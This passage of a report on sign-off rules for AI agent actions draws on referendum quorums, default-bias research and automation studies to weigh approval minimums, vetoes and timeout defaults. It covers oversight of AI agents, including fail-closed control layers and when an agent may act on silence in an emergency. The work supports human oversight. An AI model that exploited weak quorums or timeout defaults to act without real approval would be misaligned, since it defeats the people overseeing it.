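The smaller side won outright in only 3 of the 120 votes. In all three, group B had seven members and should have won, but many of them had assumed they were in the minority and stayed away. The published version, Hizen (2021), adds that expected minorities abstain more in larger groups, and recommends either no participation quorum or one so low that most voters expect turnout to exceed it easily.

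An invalid vote in this experiment was a compromise that paid both sides half, so either side could gain from making the vote invalid. In sign-off, an invalid vote usually means that the action does not happen. That is a complete victory for its opponents, so they should be more tempted to abstain. But the students were anonymous and had no stake in the question beyond a small payment. An approver who is named on a list and may have to explain an absence to a manager is less free to boycott. These experiments are good evidence about the incentives a rule creates, but they provide little evidence of how often professionals would act on them.

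### Which rule to give a panel of approvers

For most panels, the evidence favours requiring a minimum number of approvals instead of a participation quorum, and adding a rejection quorum for dangerous actions. A panel of nine might require five approvals and let any three refusals block the action. Both numbers should come from the calculation in the previous section. Under this rule, a refusal can't help an action pass by raising turnout, and anyone who sees a problem has a reason to say so, because their refusal counts toward the three that block it.

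A designer can check any other rule for the same property by listing every possible count of approvals and refusals and adding one refusal to each. If the extra refusal ever turns a blocked action into an allowed one, the rule gives opponents a reason not to vote. Nine approvers can produce only 55 counts, so the software can run this check whenever someone changes the rule.

The rejection quorum needs to be combined with the approval minimum, because a rejection quorum of three would by itself let an action through with one approval and eight people who never opened the request. Using both is also likely to cause more false refusals, particularly on requests that divide the panel. An approval quorum with a simple majority is the less strict choice for reversible actions.

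A duty to answer removes most of the problem with a participation quorum. In the earlier calculation, when only one colleague in ten fails to answer, an opponent who refuses approval blocks the action in 10.9% of cases and lets it through in 0.3%, so staying silent gains an opponent little. If everyone answers, the panel always reaches the quorum, and the rule reduces to a majority vote. A missed quorum can then reveal a fault in the process. If one approver in ten is genuinely unavailable, fewer than five of nine would respond to about one request in a thousand, so if this happens every week, the notifications are probably not arriving or people are ignoring the duty.

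The duty to respond only works if absences are visible and have consequences, and if a deputy covers for people on leave. Otherwise an opponent can try to void the vote by staying away and claiming to be busy. Approvers should also be able to record an abstention that counts towards the quorum. Without that option, people who lack the time to read a request or the knowledge to judge it may approve it just to clear the notification, which would raise turnout but reduce the share of bad requests caught.

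One argument against making people vote is Grüner and Tröger's proof that if a linear rule is the best one under compulsory voting, making voting voluntary improves welfare further, provided that voting takes little effort. The people who stop voting are nearly indifferent, so their absence barely worsens the result, and they save time. The proof assumes that people vote on their own interests and know how much they have at stake. But when an approver decides whether to delete customers' data, the approver's indifference does not make the deletion less harmful to the customers.

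The point about time does apply here. If all nine people had to answer each of 40 daily requests, they would each handle twice the daily limit suggested earlier. Requiring everyone to answer therefore suits small panels and rare, dangerous requests. A large pool that handles routine requests does better with a fixed number of approvals from whoever is available, as long as any of them can still stop the action by refusing.

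## What happened when referendums had quorums

The models and experiments in the previous section predict that a participation quorum will keep opponents of a change at home. Referendums let us check this prediction with millions of voters deciding on real laws. Quorums were not assigned to countries at random, so the record is good evidence of how a quorum can go wrong but weaker evidence of how much it lowers turnout.

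### Turnout in European referendums

*Referendum design, quorum rules and turnout* (Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães, 2010) makes the broadest comparison. Its model of voter turnout predicts that people who oppose a change and expect to be in the minority will abstain if there is a participation quorum. The paper tests this on all the referendums that EU countries held from 1970 to 2007, including those held before a country joined. Participation quorums increased abstention by more than ten percentage points, while approval quorums had no similar effect.

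An effect that large could produce the quorum paradox described earlier, for example by lowering turnout from 55% to 45% under a 50% turnout quorum.

The comparison can't fully separate the effect of the quorum from other differences between countries. Italy, for instance, has a participation quorum but also holds votes on many questions, which may tire voters whatever the rule. The Heidelberg experiment avoids this problem because the researchers set the rule themselves, and a participation quorum also led opponents to abstain there. Together, the two studies make it likely that quorums cause abstention, although the ten-point figure is less certain.

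Kouba and Haman (2021) studied when people choose a boycott over a "no" vote, using votes on whether to remove the mayor in 376 Peruvian municipalities. A removal counted only if at least half the electorate took part. Because every municipality had the same quorum, the study can't measure the effect of having one. Boycotts were more common where voters could coordinate easily. Strategic calculation explained much of the pattern, but so did imitation of nearby municipalities and past experience. The mayor's personal traits made no difference.

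### Oregon's missing "no" votes

From 1997, Oregon required a turnout of at least 50% for local votes on property taxes. Herrera and Mattozzi cite a count by Foley of 1,117 such measures, of which 141 (about one in eight) failed only because turnout was too low. Four fifths of those had a turnout above 40%. Half of them would have passed if just enough extra people had voted "no" to reach the quorum.

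If the gap to 50% turnout is filled with "no" votes, a measure keeps its majority only if more than 25% of the electorate voted "yes". About 70 of the failed measures therefore had the support of more than a quarter of registered voters. An approval quorum of 25% would have let those 70 through and blocked the other 70 or so. It would have changed nothing for the measures that did pass, because a majority on a turnout of at least 50% is more than a quarter of the electorate. This assumes that people would have voted the same way under either rule.

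Oregon's record doesn't show why people didn't vote. Most of them may have forgotten about the vote or had no opinion on it. But whatever their reasons, the rule blocked these 70 measures because too few people voted against them.

### Italy's repeal votes

Italian citizens can petition for a vote to repeal a law, and the result counts only if more than half the electorate takes part. Maniquet and Morelli list 24 questions, ranging from hunting to electoral law, that were put to a vote in 1997, 1999, 2000, 2003, 2005 and 2009, and all 24 failed because turnout was too low.

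The clearest case of strategic abstention came in 2005, when voters faced four proposals to loosen the rules on embryo research and fertility treatment. The Vatican and Catholic bishops encouraged people to stay at home, and only about a quarter of the electorate voted. Of those who voted, about 88% wanted to lift the limits on research and about 78% backed the change on fertility treatment. On the research question, about 22% of the electorate voted for the change and 3% against. Nobody can tell how many of the remaining 75% opposed it and how many didn't care. A boycott lets opponents count everyone who would have stayed at home anyway as being on their side.

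The same thing happened on 8 and 9 June 2025, as *The Global State of Direct Democracy Report 2026* (Egger and Magni-Berton, 2026) describes. Four questions would have strengthened protections for workers, and a fifth would have halved the ten years that non-EU nationals must live in Italy before applying for citizenship. A trade union confederation had gathered over four million signatures for the labour questions. Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni opposed the changes, and senior figures in her coalition encouraged people to abstain. About 30% of the electorate voted, so all five questions failed.

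Egger and Magni-Berton call the boycott effective. It's hard to know how much it contributed, because turnout was 20 points short and the vote might have failed anyway. When *Referendums in Europe* counted Italy's repeal votes, 18 of 53 had missed the quorum. Egger and Magni-Berton count only four of 34 that have reached it since 1995. The 50% rule was the same throughout, so it cannot by itself explain the change. Campaigners may have learned from earlier boycotts, as people did in Peru. A general fall in turnout would also make boycotts easier, because fewer opponents would have to stay at home to void the result.

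A boycott can also fail. In 2011 the Italian government encouraged voters to ignore four repeal questions, but more than half the electorate voted and all four repeals passed. Opponents who stayed home gave up their chance to vote against the repeals.

Italy's constitutional referendums have no quorum, unlike its repeal referendums, and the country held one of each in 2016. In April, Prime Minister Matteo Renzi urged people to boycott a repeal vote on offshore drilling, and about 31% of the electorate voted. In December, Italians voted on Renzi's own constitutional reform. Abstaining could not help either side, and both campaigned for votes. About 65% of the electorate took part, and the reform lost. The quorum probably explains only part of the 34-point gap, since a constitution matters more to most people than drilling permits and Renzi had promised to resign if the reform failed.

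### Recent votes under other rules

Some countries count only the votes on one side toward the quorum. The next table shows five recent votes under such rules, all of which also required a majority of the votes cast. The shares of the electorate are calculated from the published results, except for Lithuania's, which is official.

| Vote | Minimum share of the electorate | Turnout | Result among voters | Share reached | Outcome |
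|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania, May 2024: dual citizenship | 50% in favour | about 58% | 74.5% for | 43.4% | Change failed |
| Taiwan, August 2025: nuclear plant | 25% in favour | 29.5% | 74.2% for | about 22% | Proposal failed |
| Slovenia, November 2025: assisted dying | 20% against | 40.9% | 53.4% against | about 22% | Law rejected |
| Slovenia, October 2026: parliamentary inquiries | 20% against | almost 54% | 51.05% against | about 27% | Law rejected |
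| Slovenia, December 2026: development measures | 20% against | about 42% | 59% against | about 25% | Law rejected |

Taiwan's legislature asked voters whether the Maanshan nuclear plant should operate, subject to safety assessments. Almost three quarters of those who voted said yes, but they made up only about 22% of the electorate, too few for the proposal to pass. With the same split between yes and no, turnout would have had to reach about 34% for it to pass. Voting "no" could not have helped the yes side, yet only about 8% of the electorate did so, perhaps because opponents expected the proposal to fail.

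In Lithuania, where the change needed the support of half the electorate, a 74.5% majority was not enough, even though the vote took place alongside a presidential election and well over half the electorate took part. With that majority, turnout would have had to reach about 67%. A similar proposal had failed in 2019 with 73% in favour, and after the second failure the leadership of parliament submitted an ordinary law to achieve part of the same aim. Herrera and Mattozzi give two older examples from Germany's Weimar Republic, which had the same requirement. Proposals there in 1926 and 1929 won 93.3% and 94.5% of the vote and still failed. When the quorum is that high, voting against a change has no more effect than staying at home, and such lopsided majorities suggest that most opponents stayed at home.

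In Slovenia, by contrast, a law falls only if most voters reject it and those who reject it make up at least a fifth of the electorate. This is weaker than the rejection quorum defined earlier because it also requires a majority. Parliament passed the assisted dying law in July 2025, and a citizens' group then forced a vote by collecting 46,000 signatures, 6,000 more than it needed. Both opponents and supporters of the law had to turn out to get their way, so neither side could gain by staying at home.

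Slovenian voters have since rejected two more laws this way. The October 2026 vote was close. Primorske novice's *Izidi referendumov* (2026) put the vote against at 51.05% with more than 99% of ballots counted, and the news site Siol's *Posodobljeni izidi referendumov* (2026) reported that later counting left the rejection in place. Siol's report on the night, *Znani so prvi neuradni rezultati referendumov* (2026), gave the number of votes opponents needed as 339,706. On 6 December 2026, opponents passed the mark easily. Siol's *Kvorum dosežen, zakon je zavrnjen* (2026) reported more than 420,000 votes against with over 90% of ballots counted, and Reporter's *Referendum* (2026) reported almost 59% against at 99%.

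The level of such a quorum matters as much as its type. Denmark has a similar rule for bills passed by its parliament, but votes against must come from at least 30% of the electorate, according to the constitution's text in International IDEA's *Quorum requirements for a referendum to be valid*. None of the three Slovenian results reached that share, so all three laws would have survived in Denmark. They would probably have survived under Italy's rule as well. Turnout was below 50% in two of the votes, and in the third the law's supporters could have voided the result if about 4% of registered voters had stayed at home instead of voting for it.

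### What the Venice Commission recommends

In its *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022), the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, recommends against both participation and approval quorums. It gives the example of an electorate in which 48% favour a proposal, 5% oppose it and 47% intend to abstain. Under a 50% turnout rule, the 5% can defeat the proposal by staying at home. The Commission adds that when opponents also stay out of the campaign, fewer people hear about the issue and abstention rises further. It also warns that officials may be tempted to falsify the turnout.

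The Commission objects mainly to high approval quorums, which can make change almost impossible. A majority that wins the vote but misses the quorum will also feel cheated. In both of Lithuania's votes on dual citizenship, the majority voted in favour but missed the quorum. The Commission accepts an approval quorum or a special majority for matters of fundamental constitutional significance, such as a change from a federal to a centralised state. It also accepts a double majority of voters and regions in federal countries.

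The Commission considers both quorums bad, but its earlier study *Referendums in Europe* calls an approval quorum "considerably preferable" because a participation quorum gives even a small minority a reason to call for abstention. This agrees with Maniquet and Morelli's theorem and with the European turnout data.

Serbia followed the advice and abolished its quorum shortly before a constitutional referendum in January 2022. The Venice Commission's *Joint opinion on the constitutional and legal framework* reports that 60.24% voted for the amendments on a turnout of 30.65%, and the result was valid. About 18% of the electorate had voted for the amendments, so they would have failed under Taiwan's 25% approval quorum.

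### The case for a quorum

Results like Serbia's are the main reason people defend quorums. Maniquet and Morelli explain that those who propose a change have had time to study it and work out what they stand to gain. Other people may seem indifferent, but some would oppose the change if they knew more about it or if voting took less effort. A quorum protects them from losing to a small minority that was more motivated to vote.

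Suppose in a town of 100 voters, 12 would gain a lot from a proposal, 60 would lose a little and 28 are indifferent. If all 12 supporters vote but only 10 opponents do, the proposal passes by 12 votes to 10. Either a participation quorum of 25 or an approval quorum of 15 would stop it.

*Fixing the quorum* (Zwart, 2007) proves that a well-chosen participation quorum can make the result match what the whole population wants. But the same quorum can produce an equilibrium in which the proposal fails whatever people want. If the designer lacks the information to find the right level, setting it too high usually does more harm than setting it too low. Zwart's result therefore supports a low quorum, well below the half of the electorate that Oregon and Italy require.

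The other argument is about legitimacy, meaning whether people accept a decision as rightly made. *How Much Electoral Participation Does Democracy Require?* argues that a society can't meaningfully claim to govern itself democratically unless a critical mass of people vote. The article is about electing candidates, but the concern applies to referendums too. In April 2025, the Marshall Islands adopted six constitutional amendments in a vote with a turnout of only about 10% of registered voters. The amendments needed a two-thirds majority, which fewer than 7% of registered voters could provide at that turnout.

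Participation quorums serve this aim poorly if they discourage people from voting. In Portugal, a referendum on legalising abortion missed its turnout requirement in 2007, as an earlier one had in 1998, but parliament legalised abortion in 2007 anyway. An approval quorum prevents a small minority from deciding more directly, because it sets the minimum size of the group that can make a change. Even a 10% approval quorum would have stopped a bare two-thirds majority in the Marshall Islands, while allowing Serbia's amendments and Taiwan's nuclear proposal.

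In June 2024, 54.9% of Slovenian voters supported legal euthanasia in a non-binding referendum, but 17 months later 53.4% rejected the law that followed in a binding one. The reversal may reflect a change in who voted, because only the first referendum was held on the same day as the European elections. Some people may also have changed their minds or disliked the details of the law.

### What applies to a panel of approvers

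The same arithmetic applies to approval panels. A panel with a participation quorum can block a request because too few members voted to refuse it, just as Oregon's rule blocked taxes because too few people voted "no". A panel with a high approval quorum, such as seven out of nine, will often block requests that nearly everyone who answered supported, as Lithuania's rule did.

Boycotts could be easier to organise on a panel than in a country. Kouba and Haman found more of them where coordination was easy, and three colleagues need only one message to agree to ignore a request. Panel members also have more chances to learn the tactic. *World of Referendums 2025 edition*, from the Centre for Democracy Studies in Aarau (ZDA), counted 30 referendums in 2025, across nine countries and one territory. An approval panel may handle that many requests in a day, so approvers who see a request blocked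 because people didn't respond can use the tactic again almost immediately.

The size of the effect does not carry over to panels that approve AI actions. Italy's boycotts worked largely because millions of people would have stayed at home anyway, and a panel whose members have a duty to answer has few such people. Bishops and prime ministers also told Italians to abstain, whereas nobody campaigns against most requests to delete a file or make a payment. The lack of campaigns removes one source of organised boycotts, but it also means that nobody explains the case for refusing unless the sign-off prompt includes it.

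The legitimacy argument for quorums applies differently to AI approvals. A referendum needs broad participation because citizens have a right to a say in the laws that govern them. An organisation chooses approvers for what they know, and most of the people affected by an AI agent's action, such as customers whose records are in a database, have no vote. So when only two of nine approvers answer, the main loss is information about whether the action is safe.

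Citizens vote in secret, but their neighbours can see who goes to the polling station, so when one side boycotts, going to vote reveals a person's opinion. In the Weimar vote of 1926, someone who saw a neighbour voting could guess "yes" and be right 93 times out of 100. Sign-off software usually records every answer by name. This makes a boycott visible, but it also lets the team that wants the action to go ahead put pressure on anyone who refuses. An organisation can keep the names in a log for auditors and show the requester only the result and the reasons for any refusal, although on a panel of three the requester may still guess who objected.

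## Choosing what happens when too few people answer

If too few people answer before the deadline to meet either the approval minimum or the rejection quorum, the sign-off rule needs a default outcome. The software can refuse the action, allow it, hold the request until somebody answers, or pass it to someone else. When approvers are busy and inattentive, the default can stop more harmful requests than they do.

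### Silence as refusal and silence as consent

Suppose each request goes to three approvers, and each of them answers in time with probability 0.6, whatever the request contains. Those who answer catch 13.6% of harmful requests, as the testers in Anthropic's trial did, and are assumed to refuse 3% of harmless ones. An approver then approves a harmful request in time with probability a = 0.6 × 86.4% = 51.8%, refuses it in time with probability r = 0.6 × 13.6% = 8.2%, and otherwise does not answer in time.

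If the rule requires two approvals and silence counts as refusal, a harmful request passes with probability 3a² − 2a³. If silence counts as approval and a single refusal blocks the action, the request passes with probability (1 − r)³. The table adds a variant of each rule, and its last column shows how many requests of either kind the rule would stop if everyone who answered clicked "approve" without reading.

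| Rule | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped | Stopped if every answer is "approve" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two approvals needed, silence refuses | 47.2% | 37.8% | 35.2% |
| Same, but one refusal also blocks | 53.8% | 39.6% | 35.2% |
| Silence allows, one refusal blocks | 22.5% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Silence allows, two refusals block | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0% |

Most of the protection from requiring two approvals comes from people not answering, which makes the rule look twice as protective as a single-refusal veto. Fewer than two of the three people answer 35.2% of the time, so about three quarters of the harmful requests the rule stops would fail even if everyone who answered approved without reading. The approvers' judgement raises the share of requests stopped by 12 percentage points for harmful requests and 2.6 for harmless ones. Software that refused 35% of requests at random would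 protect the organisation as well as the silence does, without taking up anyone's time.

The veto stops fewer requests than the two-approval rule, but only ones that somebody objected to. Its stop rate is 17 percentage points higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones, compared with 9 points under the two-approval rule. This works only if one refusal is enough to stop a request. If an organisation kept its threshold of two but counted silence as approval, the share of harmful requests it stops would fall from 47.2% to 1.9%.

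Protection that depends on people not answering also disappears when they start to answer. If all three approvers always respond, the figures return to the 5.0% and 35.5% calculated earlier, and the veto becomes the safer rule. A manager who sees the panel stopping nearly half of harmful requests might think its members are vigilant, improve the notifications so that more of them answer, and lose most of the protection.

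Treating silence as refusal can still be the right choice, because allowing a harmful action may be much worse than stopping a harmless one. If three requests in every 40 are harmful, as in the earlier example, the two-approval rule does less damage than the veto whenever one harmful action is at least 16 times as bad as one wrong refusal. With approvers as accurate as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, that threshold rises to about 29 times, because the veto alone then catches 84% of harmful requests.

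These results assume that whether people answer doesn't depend on the request. But people with doubts may put off answering. If those who would refuse answer only half as often as the others, the veto stops 11.7% of harmful requests instead of 22.5%. The two-approval rule still stops 47.2%, because under that rule a missing answer has the same effect as a refusal.

The calculation also assumes that approvers are absent independently, so all three fail to answer 6.4% of requests. But a public holiday or a failed notification service makes them all miss the same requests. If silence counts as refusal, people soon notice because work stops, but if it counts as consent, every action goes ahead with no sign of a problem.

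### What research on defaults can settle

In sign-off, "status quo" can mean either the answer a prompt preselects, such as a highlighted "Approve" button, or the outcome if nobody acts. Research on defaults often mixes the two meanings. They may conflict, for instance when a request is refused if nobody answers but the prompt highlights "Approve".

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave people short scenarios. In one, participants imagined they had inherited money and chose among four investments. Some started with cash. Others learned that much of the money was already in one of the four, and that moving it would cost almost nothing in taxes and fees. People chose an option more often when the scenario presented it as the existing arrangement. Everyone had to answer, and every answer took the same effort, so the experiment shows how people treat an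 existing arrangement, not what happens when they don't answer.

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants in *When and why defaults influence decisions*. People chose an option more often when it was preselected, by an average of 0.68 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question that would otherwise split people evenly, this is roughly the difference between 35% saying yes when they have to opt in and 65% when they have to opt out. The effect varied widely, and in two studies people chose the preselected option less often. The effect was stronger when people took the default as a recommendation, as a tired approver might take a highlighted button.

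The true effect may be smaller. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations across more than 200 studies of nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that leave every option open. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier et al., 2022) reanalysed the same data. The average fell to 0.04 after adjusting for an estimate of how many disappointing results were never published. The effects also varied widely, so some nudges may still work.

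*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) avoided the problem of missing studies by including every trial that two large US nudge units had run. The average nudge in those trials raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in trials published in academic journals. Few of the nudge units' trials changed a default, and defaults belong to the group of nudges that had the largest effects in Mertens and colleagues' analysis. The dispute is therefore a reason to distrust the figure of 0.68, but it doesn't show that defaults have no effect.

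For sign-off, this uncertainty affects only the design of the prompt. A designer can avoid it by preselecting nothing and making "approve" and "refuse" equally easy to click. If nine approvers all ignore a request, the default always takes effect, so the outcome doesn't depend on psychology.

### Waiting for consent or acting unless stopped

At level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, which human-factors researchers call management by consent, the machine waits for a person to approve an action. At level 6, which they call management by exception, it acts unless a person vetoes the action. A person can approve a proposal without understanding it. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descent scenarios while responding to air traffic control instructions. Each scenario contained a conflict, either because the instruction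 had incompatible goals or because the aircraft's automation carried it out inappropriately.

The pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did worse when the fault lay in how the automation carried out the instruction, and worst when it did more than they expected. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) gives the example of some flight computers that delete every vertical constraint on the current route when a pilot changes the landing runway. Pilots often fail to notice because they check only for the changes they expect. Similarly, an approver who allows a database migration could miss that it also resets the access rights, unless the prompt lists the side effects.

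A system that acts unless stopped depends on people monitoring it, which they do badly. Olson writes that as automation took over direct control of aircraft, pilots made fewer wrong inputs but more often failed to step in when they should have. When silence counts as consent, that failure lets a harmful action go ahead.

Direct comparisons are less conclusive. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had people supervise up to four simulated drones. Cummings and Mitchell report in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that management by consent produced the best performance and awareness in that study, but that a later study by Ruff and other colleagues found no difference.

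Cummings and Mitchell ran an experiment with twelve people, each supervising four simulated drones on a bombing mission. Nine used versions of the software in which the operator had to arm and fire the weapons. For the other three, the software armed and fired by itself, but the operator had up to 30 seconds beforehand to veto each step. Targets were occasionally cancelled by chat message, so an operator with the veto had to notice the message and stop the strike.

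The twelve operators hit eight wrong targets, seven of them in the busier session. Those with the veto made more of these errors than two of the three other groups, but the difference was not statistically significant, and three people per group is too few to settle the question. The veto group did best on questions about what was currently happening, by a marginally significant margin. They had more time to watch the screen but still let wrong strikes through. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that letting a system act unless a person stops it may be unworkable where a mistake would be very serious, as with weapons, but could suit reconnaissance. The seriousness of such mistakes is a stronger reason for this advice than their data.

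People with a veto must also decide when to use it. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied air traffic controllers who would let aircraft choose their own paths and step in only for exceptions. A controller who intervenes early has little evidence to justify it, and one who waits for more may have too little time left to solve the problem. An approver with 30 seconds to cancel an agent's action faces the same choice.

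A veto also has to stop the action. In 1994 an Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya after the copilot accidentally switched on a mode that made the aircraft climb away from the runway. The pilots tried to override it by pushing on the controls, but the autopilot's design at the time did not allow that. Olson puts the death toll at 264. The equivalent for an AI agent is a "Cancel" button that closes the prompt after the command has already gone to the cloud provider.

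### Tacit approval in law

Under the EU AI Act, a regulator's silence can count as approval. A company that wants to test a high-risk AI system in real-world conditions must submit a plan to the national market surveillance authority under Article 60 (reproduced by activeMind.legal). If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the test and the plan "shall be understood to have been approved". But if national law doesn't provide for tacit approval, the company still needs an authorisation, even if no law forbids tacit approval. The same unanswered application can therefore be approved in one member state and remain pending in another.

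The Act limits what an unanswered application can lead to. Article 60 requires, among other conditions, that people be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Under Article 76, the authority can later suspend or end the test, or require changes to it. But if the authority objects, Article 76 also requires it to give its grounds and explain how the company can challenge the objection. Silence requires no explanation, so an understaffed authority does the least work by letting the test go ahead without answering.

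Article 60 originally covered real-world testing for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. A 2025 proposal published by the Council of the EU sought broader use of such testing, partly to help the car industry. The wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* also covers products listed in Section A of Annex I, such as toys and lifts. The tacit approval clause applies to testing under Article 60 in general, so it now covers those products too.

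A new *Article 60a* covers the products in Section B of the same annex, which include cars and aircraft. It requires the company and the authority to agree on a testing plan. It also lists the parts of Article 60 that apply to these products, and the list leaves out the tacit approval clause. On this wording, the authority's silence does not count as approval for tests that could put a vehicle's passengers at risk if they failed.

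A developer may also be allowed to release an AI model because a reviewer did not respond in time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed US framework under which CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI models, would evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead. The institute concludes that the requirement would constrain developers only as far as CAISI had the capacity to evaluate their models. The more models developers submitted at once, the more they would release without a finished evaluation.

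The same question arises for the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December 2026, as Targeted News Service reports. The act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). If the regulator has a backlog, how much protection such a requirement gives depends on whether the law sets a deadline and what happens to a model still under review when the deadline passes.

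Restrictions need defaults as well. A July summary of the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes emergency orders that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model posing an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, with the option of renewal. If the government did nothing further, the suspension would end even if the danger remained. The expiry protects developers from orders that officials have forgotten about, and it means that people who want the restriction to continue have to act.

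Tacit approval protects applicants from slow officials, on the grounds that a company that has submitted a proper plan has some claim to an answer. An AI agent has no such claim against its approvers, so within an organisation this argument works only when customers or colleagues are waiting for the result. Even then, it is a better reason to answer faster than to let the agent act without an answer.

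### What agent software does at a timeout

Designs for controlling agents mostly treat silence as a reason not to act. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a control layer between an agent and its tools that permits, denies or defers each action. Deferred actions wait for human approval. The layer "fails closed", meaning that a missing policy, a crash or a timeout never leads to permission. Fatmi triggered a timeout or an emergency stop in 200 tests, and all of them ended in denial or deferral. The tests ran on a single computer with simulated requests, so they show that the mechanism works as designed but don't measure how often real approvers fail to respond.

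| Design | If nobody answers |
|---|---|
| AWS multi-party approval | Refuse after 24 hours |
| *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* | Refuse or hold, as the organisation chooses |
| Fatmi's control layer | Refuse or hold |
| Pan and Hou (2026), in *Agent-First Tool APIs* | Hold until someone answers |
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, for medium-risk actions | Allow after a short period such as 30 seconds |

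Pan and Hou built their system for software that manages work orders in chains of stores. Of its 85 tools, 20 require approval. The software also raises a request's risk level when the action can't be undone or affects more than ten items, so the same tool may run without approval on one ticket but require it for fifty. When a request needs approval, the software saves it with all its details, notifies the agent that it is pending, and lets the agent work on something else. After approval, the action resumes where it stopped.

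Holding works well when the agent has other work to do and the request doesn't go out of date. It loses nothing if people are late, whereas a refusal makes the requester start again. But held requests pile up: with the three approvers from the earlier example, about 15 of each day's 40 requests would get neither two approvals nor two refusals. If nobody went back to them, about 77 would be waiting after a five-day week, and whoever cleared the queue on Monday would decide far more than the 20 requests a day suggested earlier.

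A late approval can also authorise an action after circumstances have changed. Suppose an agent asks on Friday to delete an unused database, and a team starts using it over the weekend. Pan and Hou's saved copy ensures that the agent deletes the database it named, but not that deleting it is still a good idea. Fatmi's system ties each permission to the policy version and to a digital fingerprint of the system's state. It rejected all 50,000 attempts to act on an outdated policy. A held deletion needs a similar check just before it runs, covering facts such as when someone last used the database.

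A hold can still allow a smaller version of the action to go ahead. The Center for American Progress says that OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request. On 8 July 2026, Axios reported that the government had agreed to a broad release. Similarly, an agent waiting for permission to email 10,000 customers could send the message to ten colleagues, as long as doing so is harmless by itself.

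### Passing the request to someone else

A system that escalates unanswered requests still needs a default, because the next person may not answer either. Whether escalation improves safety depends on how carefully that person reads the request.

Suppose every request that gets neither two approvals nor two refusals from the three approvers goes to a senior colleague, who decides alone and answers 90% of these requests in time. If the colleague doesn't answer in time, the request is refused.

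| What happens to undecided requests | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Refused at once | 47.2% | 37.8% |
| Passed to someone who catches 13.6% | 12.0% | 4.9% |
| Passed to someone who catches 75.8% | 37.4% | 8.7% |

In the second row, the senior colleague approves almost everything, so escalation turns most lapsed requests into approvals. This is worse than the single-refusal veto, which stops 22.5% of harmful requests with about as many false refusals. In the last row, the colleague performs like the volunteers who saw an action's consequence stated explicitly. Escalation then removes most of the false refusals but lowers the share of harmful requests stopped by about ten percentage points.

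The person at the next level therefore needs time and a good prompt more than seniority. A director who receives 15 leftover requests on top of a full day's work is likely to answer them as the testers did. It also helps to show that person whether the request was escalated only because people did not answer, or whether someone also refused it. A prompt that reads only "pending approval" hides the refusal.

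### Matching the default to the action

The right default depends on whether anyone can undo the action and how much harm a delay would do.

| | Delay does little harm | Delay does serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to undo** | Hold, then refuse | Allow, with notice and a working veto |
| **Impossible to undo** | Refuse | Pass to someone on call, then take the safest step available |

Refusal is the natural default for deletions, payments and messages to outsiders, because the agent can ask again and a wrong refusal usually wastes some hours of work. For actions that are easy to undo and can wait, holding the request saves the requester from asking twice, but the hold should end in refusal so that old requests don't accumulate.

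Treating silence as consent makes sense for a narrow set of actions that someone might reasonably want to stop but that help only if they happen soon, such as moving customers to a backup server when the main one slows down. An action that is easy to undo and can do little harm probably didn't need approval to begin with.

Emergencies reverse the usual reasoning, because inaction can be the harmful outcome. Let h be the probability that the action is a mistake, L the damage if it is, and D the damage from failing to act when the action was right. If nobody has answered and the silence carries no information, allowing the action does less harm when

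(1 − h) × D > h × L.

Suppose an agent that monitors a company's network at night asks to disconnect a server that seems to have been hacked. One in ten of these alarms is false. Disconnecting a healthy server costs $10,000 in lost business, while leaving a hacked one connected costs $200,000. Leaving the server connected therefore has an expected cost of 0.9 × $200,000 = $180,000, compared with 0.1 × $10,000 = $1,000 for disconnecting it. If the people on call don't respond within a few minutes, the agent should disconnect the server.

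The same agent might also ask to erase the server and reinstall it. Once the server is off the network, erasing it immediately might prevent only another $5,000 of damage, an expected saving of 0.9 × $5,000 = $4,500. Erasing a healthy server might destroy data worth $1 million, an expected loss of 0.1 × $1 million = $100,000. The request to erase should be denied if too few people answer, even though it is part of the same emergency. Anyone writing the rule should split an emergency response into steps and give each its own default, comparing each step with the safest step already taken rather than with doing nothing.

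Some emergencies, such as the restart of a safety-critical industrial process, may have no safe step, and no default can then replace a competent person. In those cases the organisation has to pay for someone to be on call or keep the agent away from the decision. Where a safe step exists, people should name it in advance, along with the measurements that trigger it, so that the agent can't choose its own default by declaring an emergency.

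## Choosing how long a request stays open

Giving people longer to answer a request brings in more answers, so the default applies less often and a refusal is more likely to arrive in time. It also makes the agent, and anyone relying on its work, wait longer. To shorten the wait, software can count answers as they arrive and close the request early once the missing ones are unlikely to change the result.

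### When the answers so far are enough

*Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules* (Bhatt, Gehrlein and Valkanova, 2026) works out when a group should stop waiting for votes. In the paper's model, a fixed number of people must accept or reject a proposal before a deadline. Each has a settled view and votes at most once, at a time nobody controls. After each batch of votes, a planner either acts on the leading side or takes a fixed penalty to wait for more. The planner earns a reward for choosing what most of the whole group wants, including the people who haven't voted.

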